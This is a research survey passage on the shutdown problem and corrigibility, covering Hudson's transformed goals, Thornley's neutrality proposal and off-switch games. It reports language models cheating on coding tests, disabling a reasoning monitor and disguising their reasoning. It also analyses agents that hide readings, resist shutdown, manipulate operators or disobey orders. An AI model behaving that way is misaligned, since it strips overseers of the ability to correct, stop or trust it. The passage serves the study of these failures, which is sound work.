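The plant runs in Open and accepts corrections, so operators see every reading and stop half the runs. Any positive δ gives the same result, because it adds the same amount to every mode. The optimizer earns the bonus for being willing to accept a correction, whether or not one arrives, so attracting more corrections in Provoke doesn't increase the bonus.

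Without the fourth step, the optimizer would have a reason to protect its new objective, since a correction might prevent it from earning later scores. With the step, it still takes the plant's future into account because the forecast includes future output, so overhauling a pump today can earn the highest score today.

The transformation also works when operators stop every strong batch. A compensated optimizer then hides its readings because its uncorrected Open runs are all weak. An optimizer that refused corrections would complete strong and weak batches alike, so its forecast for Open is still 10. Causal indifference gives the same figure by assuming that the correction line has been disconnected. But the system can actually refuse corrections, so it can learn from experience what happens when it does.

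The drawback of providing that experience is that some corrections have to fail during training. Hudson suggests that even the accepting version should accept only some of the time at first, and more often as training goes on. Runs in which no correction arrives also help, because refusing and accepting then lead to the same outcome. Operators who stop strong batches for fear of an explosion would have the same objection to this training as they had to safely interruptible learners.

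### What the theorem covers

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if making it certain to survive every correction sent through the designated channels would not change the optimizer's best actions. An optimizer with such a goal gains nothing by preventing those corrections. The transformation turns any *basic* goal into a corrigible one (Theorem 3.1). A goal is basic if its score doesn't depend on what goal the optimizer has, so a goal that awarded points for never changing goals would not be basic.

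Under the theorem, the transformation also doesn't reduce performance before the first correction arrives. Until then, the transformed optimizer can take the same underlying actions as the original and get the same expected task score. This part of the theorem assumes that an action affects the surroundings the same way whatever the optimizer's goal is. People may treat a correctable system differently, but Hudson expects the difference to help, since they would probably cooperate with it more.

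The original optimizer in this comparison can refuse corrections. This matters for the plant because an optimizer with a working refusal switch would choose Open anyway, so the transformed optimizer loses nothing by choosing it too.

The guarantee covers only designated channels. If the operators respond to a refused correction by cutting the power, refusing is no longer free, and the plant hides its readings, as it did when Taylor's die blocked the button and operators cut the power instead. The designer could designate the power switch too, but would then need to give the optimizer a free way to refuse a power cut.

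The problem with the emergency valve also returns. An optimizer that refuses corrections never needs the valve, so skipping maintenance has the better forecast, 10 units instead of 9.99. Hudson does address one kind of preparation, ensuring that any new agents the optimizer creates are also correctable. An extended version lets the optimizer refuse corrections to those agents as well, and subtracts more points for creating an uncorrectable agent than the optimizer could gain from it. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents, which Hudson suggests approximating for now with actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal.

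### Tests of the transformation

In the first of Hudson's gridworlds, an agent had to cross two tiles on its way to a goal, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile used the designated channel, whose signal the agent could refuse. The agent could also disable either tile in advance by pressing a button. Hudson compared five versions of an actor-critic learner, training each version 64 times. In this type of learner, one part of a neural network chooses actions and another predicts reward.

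The transformed learner accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, and in 92% when the other tile was already off. The designated tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, so these figures are about as high as possible. No other version accepted the shutdown in more than 10% of runs. The most telling comparison is with a learner that could not refuse. It obeyed every signal it received, but in 63% of runs, or 80% with the other tile off, it first pressed the button that disabled the designated tile. Forcing the learner to obey led it to prevent the signal, as it does in the plant.

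The intended behaviour in this test included disabling the tile outside the designated channel. An operator who reaches for the power switch is also outside that channel, so the same behaviour could include stopping the operator.

In the second gridworld, agents picked ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. The transformed learner accepted an update in 95–98% of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was. The ordinary learner refused an update in about 95% of runs. The learner that could not refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces per run, compared with 5.15 unsupervised unripe pieces. Giving a large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful,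 but the acceptance rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. Another model monitored their written reasoning, and Hudson warned them in the prompt that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. The models could switch off the monitor by writing a line to a settings file.

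| Result, average of three models | Ordinary goal, monitor fixed | Ordinary goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal, monitor can be disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Disguised their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73% to 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mainly shows that the models followed an instruction. The ordinary prompt told them to pass the tests without getting caught, while the transformed one told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it.

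The middle column also fits the theory poorly. The models disguised their reasoning about as often as before, even though being able to disable the monitor should have made disguise pointless. Kimi-K2.5, which accounted for most of the disguise, disguised its reasoning in 47% of cases when it could disable the monitor and 42% when it could not. Hudson expects the transformation to be more robust if developers apply it in training.

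### Influence that costs nothing

The transformation discourages the optimizer from preventing corrections only when preventing them lowers its score. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and recommends building the channel so that disrupting it always lowers the score at least a little. Suppose the plant had a mode that hid readings without reducing output. That mode and Open would both score 10 + δ, and the optimizer might choose either. If diverting electricity from the sensors raised output to 10.05 units, the optimizer would divert it.

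A designer can make a cable hard to cut, but it is more difficult to make people's beliefs hard to influence. For a system that writes its own reports, a misleading sentence takes no more effort than an accurate one, and the transformation gives the system no reason to prefer either one.

In Hudson's proposal, any incentive to keep people informed must come from the original goal. The designer could, for example, add an award of 0.1 points for leaving the readings visible. Soares and colleagues distrusted such additions because the optimizer would keep searching for ways around them. Under Hudson's proposal, the optimizer would gain nothing from fewer corrections, so a small award could break a tie. But the award would not outweigh a task benefit larger than 0.1 points, and the designer would still have to define what counts as informing people. Hudson notes that an optimizer may also prevent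 a shutdown as an unintended side effect, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to the button

While Hudson keeps the original goal and changes how the optimizer pursues it, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which kinds of preference cause the trouble. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The chance of a press is g if the agent leaves the button alone, falls to f if it tries to prevent a press, and rises to h if it tries to cause one. The agent's choice changes nothing else about what follows.

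Thornley proves three theorems about such agents:

- An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which it is pressed will try to cause one.
- An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of those two preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

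The first theorem assumes conditions that look harmless. For example, the agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must favor a higher chance of a preferred outcome and plan by predicting its own later choices. It must also have no preference about interfering with the button apart from the effects of doing so. These conditions cover a wider class of agents than the expected-score maximizers that Soares and colleagues studied.

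The third theorem matches the plant example, where the agent gives up one unit by hiding the readings to make a correction less likely. Thornley uses the theorems to guide design. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions, so a designer can ask which of them a useful agent could safely violate.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's answer is to give up completeness, the requirement that an agent either rank any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even after the law firm offers another ten dollars a year. This person isn't indifferent between the two careers, because if they were, the extra ten dollars would make them prefer law.

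Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is a whole history of what happens, and its length is the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal. The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories with the same shutdown time, but none between histories with different shutdown times. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

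Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world can't directly choose how long it runs before shutdown, so it wouldn't simply toss a coin over whether to resist. Whatever it does, every length has some probability, and its actions only shift those probabilities. The argument then relies on the principle that an agent with no preference among shutdown times won't give up anything to make one time more likely than another, which Thornley calls *neutrality*. Similarly, if an ice-cream shop picked your flavour by spinning a wheel and you had no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay the server to bias the wheel.

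One of Thornley's examples is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can allow or resist a shutdown.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown. The neutral agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time and always allows the shutdown, because allowing is better at both times: resisting uses up a paperclip's worth of effort. The same argument applies whenever resisting takes some effort or resources and brings no other benefit, which Thornley expects to be nearly always. The agent's beliefs can remain accurate, since it knows that resisting would work and doesn't care.

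In the plant, a corrected run yields 2 units in both Open and Screened, while an uncorrected run yields 10 in Open and 9 in Screened. A neutral optimizer therefore leaves its readings visible. Neutrality alone can't rank Open against Rush, because Rush is better when a correction comes and Open is better when it doesn't. For such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition: the agent adds up its scores for each shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. That gives Open 2 + 10 = 12 and Rush 8 + 8 = 16, so the optimizer chooses Rush, as it did under causal indifference. Awarding points for stopping in time fixes this here too.

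The two designs are similar because an agent that meets Thornley's stronger condition behaves as if it could not affect when it is shut down. Unlike a compensated optimizer, such an agent has a reason to maintain the emergency valve.

### Where neutrality gives way

Thornley discusses several cases in which a neutral agent may still interfere. It might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. A neutral agent may also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley considers this less worrying, because the easiest way for the agent to get a capable helper is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too.

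A neutral agent will also not make an effort to conceal what it is doing in order to delay shutdown. This would help overseers a great deal wherever concealment takes effort, but like Hudson's transformation, neutrality does not determine whether the agent will conceal its actions when doing so takes no effort.

The more serious difficulty arises when the agent can learn something from the time of shutdown. In a second version of the paperclip example, an agent that resists and survives takes this as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects to make ten paperclips afterwards. Resisting is then better in the late column, and neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and rarely succeed. Such effects should also fade as the agent learns how powerful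 it is.

Neutral agents, like compensated ones, can also manage the news. In Thornley's example, before a coin toss, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well. Building the robot raises the amount the agent expects, given a late shutdown, from $2.50 to about $3.33, so it builds the robot. Thornley considers the problem minor in practice, because the agent must use resources to commit itself in advance. Once it has seen the coin, it will no longer spend resources to resist.

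The plant shows that such a commitment can be ordinary. When operators stop only the strong Open batches, Screened yields more than Open in uncorrected runs and the same in corrected ones, so neutrality itself requires the optimizer to hide the readings. The optimizer needs no robot to do this, because it chooses the mode before anyone knows how strong the batch is. The effect will not fade with experience, because each batch's strength is random.

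### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's proposal comes with a training method. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that decreases when an agent keeps choosing histories of the same length, and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row. In the i-th round, a coin of value c earns

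λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the present length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, if an agent chose the short history in the first two rounds, choosing it again earns 0.9 times the basic reward and switching earns 1.11 times. But the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible within it.

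In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied this reward to larger neural networks. They trained agents on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones, each with a button that delayed shutdown. They measured *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available lengths, and *usefulness* by the share of the available coins it collected, given the length it had chosen.

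| Training algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents did better on the gridworlds they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from memorizing those worlds.

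They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice versions of the task. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short history 564 times and the best long one 436 times, and never chose a worse option. In another test, a model could influence a human overseer to get more time. The model with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases, and the one with the new training in 47%. Since there were only two options, a model that had merely learned to choose at random would influence the overseer about as often as the one with the new training.

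An updated version of *Towards shutdownable agents* addresses this concern with a better test. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 500 questions in which influencing the time of shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each possible shutdown time. Before training, Qwen chose influence with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. A general drift towards random choice would have moved both figures towards 0.5. The share of questions on which influence was the most likely answer also fell, from more than half to at most 1% for each model.

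This is encouraging, because the training questions offered only certain outcomes and the models had to extend what they learned to uncertain ones. But a neutral agent would never choose influence in this test, and the trained models still chose it with a probability of about a quarter. When the models gave up nothing by influencing shutdown, Qwen was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score for every possible shutdown time. These tests all use questions with labelled answers, whereas *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

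Thornley hopes that neutrality will be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe the length an agent chooses. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. If neutrality turned out to be just as hard to instil, it would be of little use as a backup for agents whose values had gone wrong.

### What a request tells the agent

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes both the theorems and the remedy in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that continuing may lead to disaster, which could make the agent favour shutdown. It also means that an agent that cares at all about what people want will no longer be indifferent to whether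 it has interfered with the button, so one of the theorem's conditions fails.

Thorstad accepts that the theorem would still apply to agents that care little about human wishes or badly misunderstand them, but thinks Thornley has not shown that agents will be like this. Thornley argues that it is hard to create an agent that *always* does what people want, but an agent could fall well short of that and still heed an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

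This is a fair criticism of the theorems as evidence that AI threatens human survival, which is Thorstad's main subject. It does less to address influence that comes before a request. In Thorstad's revised model, people can make their request before the agent decides what to do about the button, but the plant chooses its mode before the operators have seen anything to object to. If it hides the readings, the operators may never make the request that would have changed its beliefs.

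### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also argues that neutral agents reason like a tax dodger who says, "Either I will go to jail or I won't, and in both cases I would rather have kept the money." The tax dodger ignores that paying taxes makes jail less likely. Neutral agents similarly ignore that pressing a button could give them more time to do useful work. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or delay shutdown and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent collects 4 every time, while a perfectly neutral one takes each coin half the time and averages 3. The neutral agent would do the same if the second coin were worth 1,000.

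Thornley had anticipated the charge that the agent is irrational. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no preference between a longer history and a shorter one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. This answers the charge, but the agent's owner does have a preference and bears the loss.

Thornley's own example suggests that the loss can be large. An agent working for a user can earn $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of staying in operation and earning another $100. Or it can steal $2, with a 99% chance that people shut it down before it can earn the $100. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft $3. The neutral agent steals, because theft yields a dollar more whether or not shutdown comes early. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and then retrain it to avoid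 theft. Neutral agents can still invest for the long term, as long as the investment doesn't depend on changing when shutdown comes.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. They write that the total number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "usefulness", but an agent that maximized it would have to prefer longer histories and so might resist shutdown.

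Hudson objects that neutrality also fails to ensure that an agent is correctable, because a neutral agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Suppose the plant has received a stop command that fails one time in a million. It can spend its last moments closing valves, which is worth 5 points if it stops and nothing if it doesn't. Or it can prepare the next batch, which is worth nothing if it stops and 10 points if it doesn't. An agent that adds up the two scores and ignores their probabilities prepares the next batch.

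Thornley's method lets a designer give less weight to some shutdown times than to others. If points after a failed command counted for less than half as much, the plant would close its valves. But the designer has to set these weights in training, and they don't change when a command arrives. A weight low enough to make the agent wind down properly after a command would also make it care less about the future on days when nobody intends to stop it.

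## Giving the optimizer a reason to want corrections

The designs so far try to stop the optimizer from caring whether a correction arrives. Even when they succeed, they give it no reason to care whether the people correcting it know what they are doing. Another approach exempts nothing and gives the optimizer the objective of doing what a person wants. The optimizer doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats a correction as evidence about what the person wants. Thorstad uses the same idea to argue that a request to stop can make an agent favour stopping.

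The approach comes from *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a model in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows. The machine has to infer what the person wants from what the person does.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this model to a stop button. An optimizer is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the optimizer has only a probability distribution over it. The optimizer has three options:

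- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the optimizer off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action whenever U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting can't be worth less, because the person chooses separately for each value of U, while the optimizer has to make one choice for all of them. The advantage of waiting is

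Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first quantity in the brackets is the advantage over switching off, and the second is the advantage over acting at once. Δ is positive whenever the optimizer thinks the action could turn out either good or bad (Theorem 1).

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Taking it is worth 6 − 4 = 2, dropping it is worth 0, and leaving the decision to the person is worth 6, because the person would allow the action only if it were good. The optimizer would defer even if it were 99% sure that the action was good, since acting would then be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9.

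This works only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning triggered the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the optimizer would do better to disable the switch. The optimizer in the original chemical plant is in this position, because a correction lowers its score and gives it no information about what the score should have been.

### People who make mistakes

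Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If the person errs with probability e in either direction, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This exceeds the 2 units from acting only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, with stakes still at ±10, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). The optimizer therefore defers when e is below 1 − p, that is, when the person errs less often than the optimizer would by acting.

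Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10 and stakes of ±10, the person errs about 27% of the time. Deferring is worth 3.3, so the optimizer defers. With stakes of ±1, the same person errs 47.5% of the time. Deferring is worth only 0.125, compared with 0.2 for acting, so the optimizer acts.

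When the optimizer's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the optimizer's best guess. The subtracted term is what the optimizer would lose if the person overruled it at random. The optimizer therefore defers to a discerning person when it is uncertain, but not to an erratic person when it is confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

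*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the optimizer's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier reformulation left out the machine's learning about human preferences, and proposes a version that includes it.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. They prove that the best robot follows every order if and only if the person is rational (Theorem 3). If the person is fallible, a robot that sometimes disobeys serves them better on average, provided its model of the person is right. In their example, a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in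 the snow, but not when a child switches to manual mode by accident.

CIRL therefore doesn't guarantee compliance. An optimizer that defers because deferring scores higher will disobey when disobeying scores higher.

### A reason to inform people

Suppose the chemical plant is now run to satisfy its operators' wishes. A batch is sound with probability 0.6 and contaminated otherwise. A sound batch is worth +10 to the operators, a contaminated one is worth −10, and a stopped run is worth 0. Hiding readings makes the operators err more often, and Rush leaves them no time to decide.

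| Mode | Operators' error rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.1 | 5 |
| Screened | 0.3 | 3 |
| Rush | No decision in time | 2 |

The optimizer chooses Open. It still has a control incentive on the correction, because an Open run with the corrections of a Screened run would be worth 3 instead of 5. But the incentive is now to show the operators the readings instead of hiding them, and an optimizer that found them hidden would give up as much as 2 units to reveal them.

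It would also give up to 3 units to repair a broken stop button, since without a working button it could only act on its own judgment, which is worth 2. A spill after a correction harms the operators, so the optimizer also weighs maintaining the emergency valve against the real chance of a spill. It doesn't neglect the valve, as a compensated optimizer would, or exaggerate how often the valve will be needed, as a causally indifferent one would.

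*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an assistant that reveals its own failures. The assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person skips it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on. The paper contrasts this with training on human ratings, where earlier research found an incentive to hide error messages.

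They also prove that an assistant with no private information can always reach the best joint result without reducing what the person sees (Theorem 4.2).

### When influence becomes manipulation

The optimizer benefits from corrections it can use, and these don't always come from well-informed people. Carey and Everitt show the difference with a pair of models. An operator wants one of three outcomes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and reports which one. The system can manipulate the operator beforehand, and it chooses the outcome after hearing the report. In one model, manipulation raises the reported number by one, with 2 becoming 0. In the other, it lowers the number by one. (Carey and Everitt's text describes the second operator as always reporting accurately, but the decoding rule they give for that case fits only a report that manipulation lowers.)

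If the system believes the first model, it manipulates the operator and subtracts one from the report to deliver exactly what the operator wanted. When the model is right, this is worth slightly more than the 2/3 from leaving the operator alone and following the report. When the model is wrong, the system picks a wrong outcome every time and gets −2/3, which is worse than the 0 from shutting down.

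Uncertainty about people gives some protection against manipulation. If manipulation added 0.1 to the payoff, the system would need to be about 93% sure of its model before manipulating was worth the risk. But a system that is sure and wrong is hard to correct, because it also interprets the operator's complaints using the wrong rule.

This kind of manipulation works because the optimizer makes the final choice. In the basic off-switch game, the person's decision takes effect directly, so distorting it leads to worse outcomes. If the optimizer instead hears the person's report and then decides, a distorted report is as useful as an honest one, as long as the optimizer knows how to decode it.

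Even when the decision takes effect directly, the optimizer can gain by hiding information. Suppose some readings at the plant look alarming but are usually harmless. If the operators see every reading, they stop 20% of sound batches and let no contaminated ones through, so a run is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If the optimizer hides the alarming readings, they stop only 5% of sound batches but let through 10% of contaminated ones. A run is then worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5.3, so the optimizer hides the readings, this time for the operators' benefit.

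Emmons and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person chooses between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth 0. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. The person errs more often when the options look close in value, so someone who knows that the better setting is worth only 1 chooses less carefully. With β = 1, the average result is about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

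An assistant may also show people something false in order to learn about them. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two computers, both suited to ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, because the person's choice will then reveal which kind to book for later jobs. This saves the person from answering questions, but it is deception by most standards.

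Open communication removes some of these motives. If a person and an assistant can exchange messages freely, there is always a best joint strategy in which the assistant hides nothing and the person takes what they see at face value (Theorem 5.3). Emmons and colleagues point out that in practice messages take time and effort, and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. The theorem also assumes the person plays the best strategy, so it doesn't cover the person who does better with the summary.

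The optimizer could also change what people want, so that their wishes become easier to satisfy. Neth (2025) raises this concern in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* and notes that letting people switch the system off would not solve it. The formal models avoid the problem by treating the person's wishes as fixed. At the plant, an optimizer whose objective counted the operators' new wishes would raise its score from 5 to 10 if it could persuade them to value every batch at +10.

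### When the optimizer knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the optimizer knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code to do it. The person knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

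| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 agrees, for an average of 2, so the overall average is 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person then knows from the question that the code is modern, and the overall average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

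If the assistant could tell the person what kind of code it had, always asking would be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss. By contrast, an assistant that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the person better information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating systems, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the best assistant always asks before running code. When the person sees the full number, the average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one kind of code without asking. Extra communication can have the same effect, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the assistant one more message takes it from always asking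 to almost never asking.

They also consider a person who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving this person more information can make the joint result worse, so the assistant may have an incentive to provide less. A designer therefore can't assume that better displays will make the optimizer defer more often.

The assistant skips the question only when doing so gets the person a better result, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. For example, someone might accept a slightly lower average payoff in return for always having the last word. A designer could try to include that preference in the objective, but would then have to specify part of what the optimizer was supposed to learn.

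### Wrong priors

Deference also depends on the optimizer's initial beliefs. Carey's game with the sign error shows how a mistake in those beliefs can make the stop button useless. The faulty system values the risky option at either 2 or 54, both higher than the value it expects from the safe option or from shutting down. A shutdown instruction can change the system's estimate of which figure is right, but continuing looks better either way. The system ignores the instruction even though, as the theory recommends, it is uncertain about what the person wants.

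Milli and colleagues describe a similar failure. Suppose a robot scores actions by adding up weighted features, and three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions scores at least as high as the middle one, so the middle action is never the single best choice. If the middle action is to do nothing and the person orders it, the robot will conclude that the order was a mistake.

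Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed, but this approach relies on those assurances. A system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works correctly.

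Neth shows how little human error it takes to end deference when the optimizer is confident. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for a traveller, and it thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking a traveller who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer misleads the assistant with probability e, asking is worth

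0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

The assistant stops deferring once the error rate e exceeds about 1.2%. That many errors could come from a noisy channel or from people who misjudge or misstate what they want.

The assistant would still be willing to listen. If 2% of answers are misleading, there is about a 16% chance that a traveller who refuses would have liked the hotel. Booking after a refusal is then worth about 2.8 on average, so the assistant hears the refusal and books anyway. Neth uses this to distinguish learning the answer, which leaves the assistant all its options, from deferring to it, which gives up the option of overruling it.

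A referee objected that an assistant with good reason to expect misleading answers shouldn't always defer. Neth agrees, provided the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers hoped that uncertainty would spare them from specifying the right objective. If deference requires the right prior instead, they have to specify that, which is presumably just as hard.

A designer can make the optimizer more willing to defer by lowering its confidence, but it will then sometimes defer when acting is better. Suppose an action is good with probability 0.9 and the person errs 20% of the time. Acting is worth 8 units on average and deferring is worth 7. If the designer sets the optimizer's estimate of the probability to 0.6, it will defer and lose 1 unit per decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the optimizer has more actions to choose from. They conclude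 that an overconfident optimizer is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

In the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick makes a similar point that a prior so broad that the system always waits would defeat the purpose of automating the task. Nalisnick also notes that it may be hard to make sure the system carries out the action it showed the person. The person's approval means little if the system does something else.

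As a more selective remedy, Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot a richer model of what the person cares about. In their simulations, a robot obeyed too rarely when its model left out features the person cared about, and more often when its model included irrelevant extra features. They also recommend estimating the person's preferences from the orders alone, without a prior. A robot that does this follows the first order whenever any other robot of the same general type would, and it can treat its own early disobedience as a sign that its model is missing something. Carey replies that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error will still resist correction when its model is wrong in other ways.

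### Agents that avoid information

The optimizer's reason to wait is closely related to a theorem by I. J. Good (1967), which shows that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth points out that the theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may refuse it too.

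An agent also has difficulty being certain that it will update correctly. Exact updating is so demanding that large systems will probably have to approximate it, and a sensible agent would allow for faults in its hardware. If there is any chance of a faulty update, the agent does best to refuse information in some situations.

A referee suggested not building agents with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want the machines that act for them to be sensitive to it too. This part of the argument shows that such attitudes could matter, but not how often they would. The objection about misleading answers seems more serious, because ordinary human error is enough to cause the problem.

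### Fully updated deference

The optimizer gains from deferring only while it can still learn something from the person. Suppose the plant's operators have allowed one run of a new product, and they judge correctly nine times in ten. Their approval raises the odds that the product is sound from 3:2 to 27:2. They now order the optimizer to stop the next run. If it treats this as a second independent judgment of the same question, the odds fall back to 3:2 and it expects to gain 2 units by continuing, so one earlier approval is enough to make it ignore the order. After two approvals, it would expect to gain 8.6 units by ignoring the order.

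This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. An optimizer that has learned all it can about what people want treats any further disagreement as their mistake. Milli and colleagues prove a version of this, in which a robot whose estimates converge on the truth will in the long run follow an order only when the order is the best action anyway (Theorem 2).

If the estimates converge on the truth, the person gains from the disobedience. But an optimizer with a wrong model can also become certain of its estimates, and it will then ignore people just as confidently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine may know exactly what someone wants and still lack a crucial fact about the world. The person would then be right to press the button, but the machine would have no incentive to obey.

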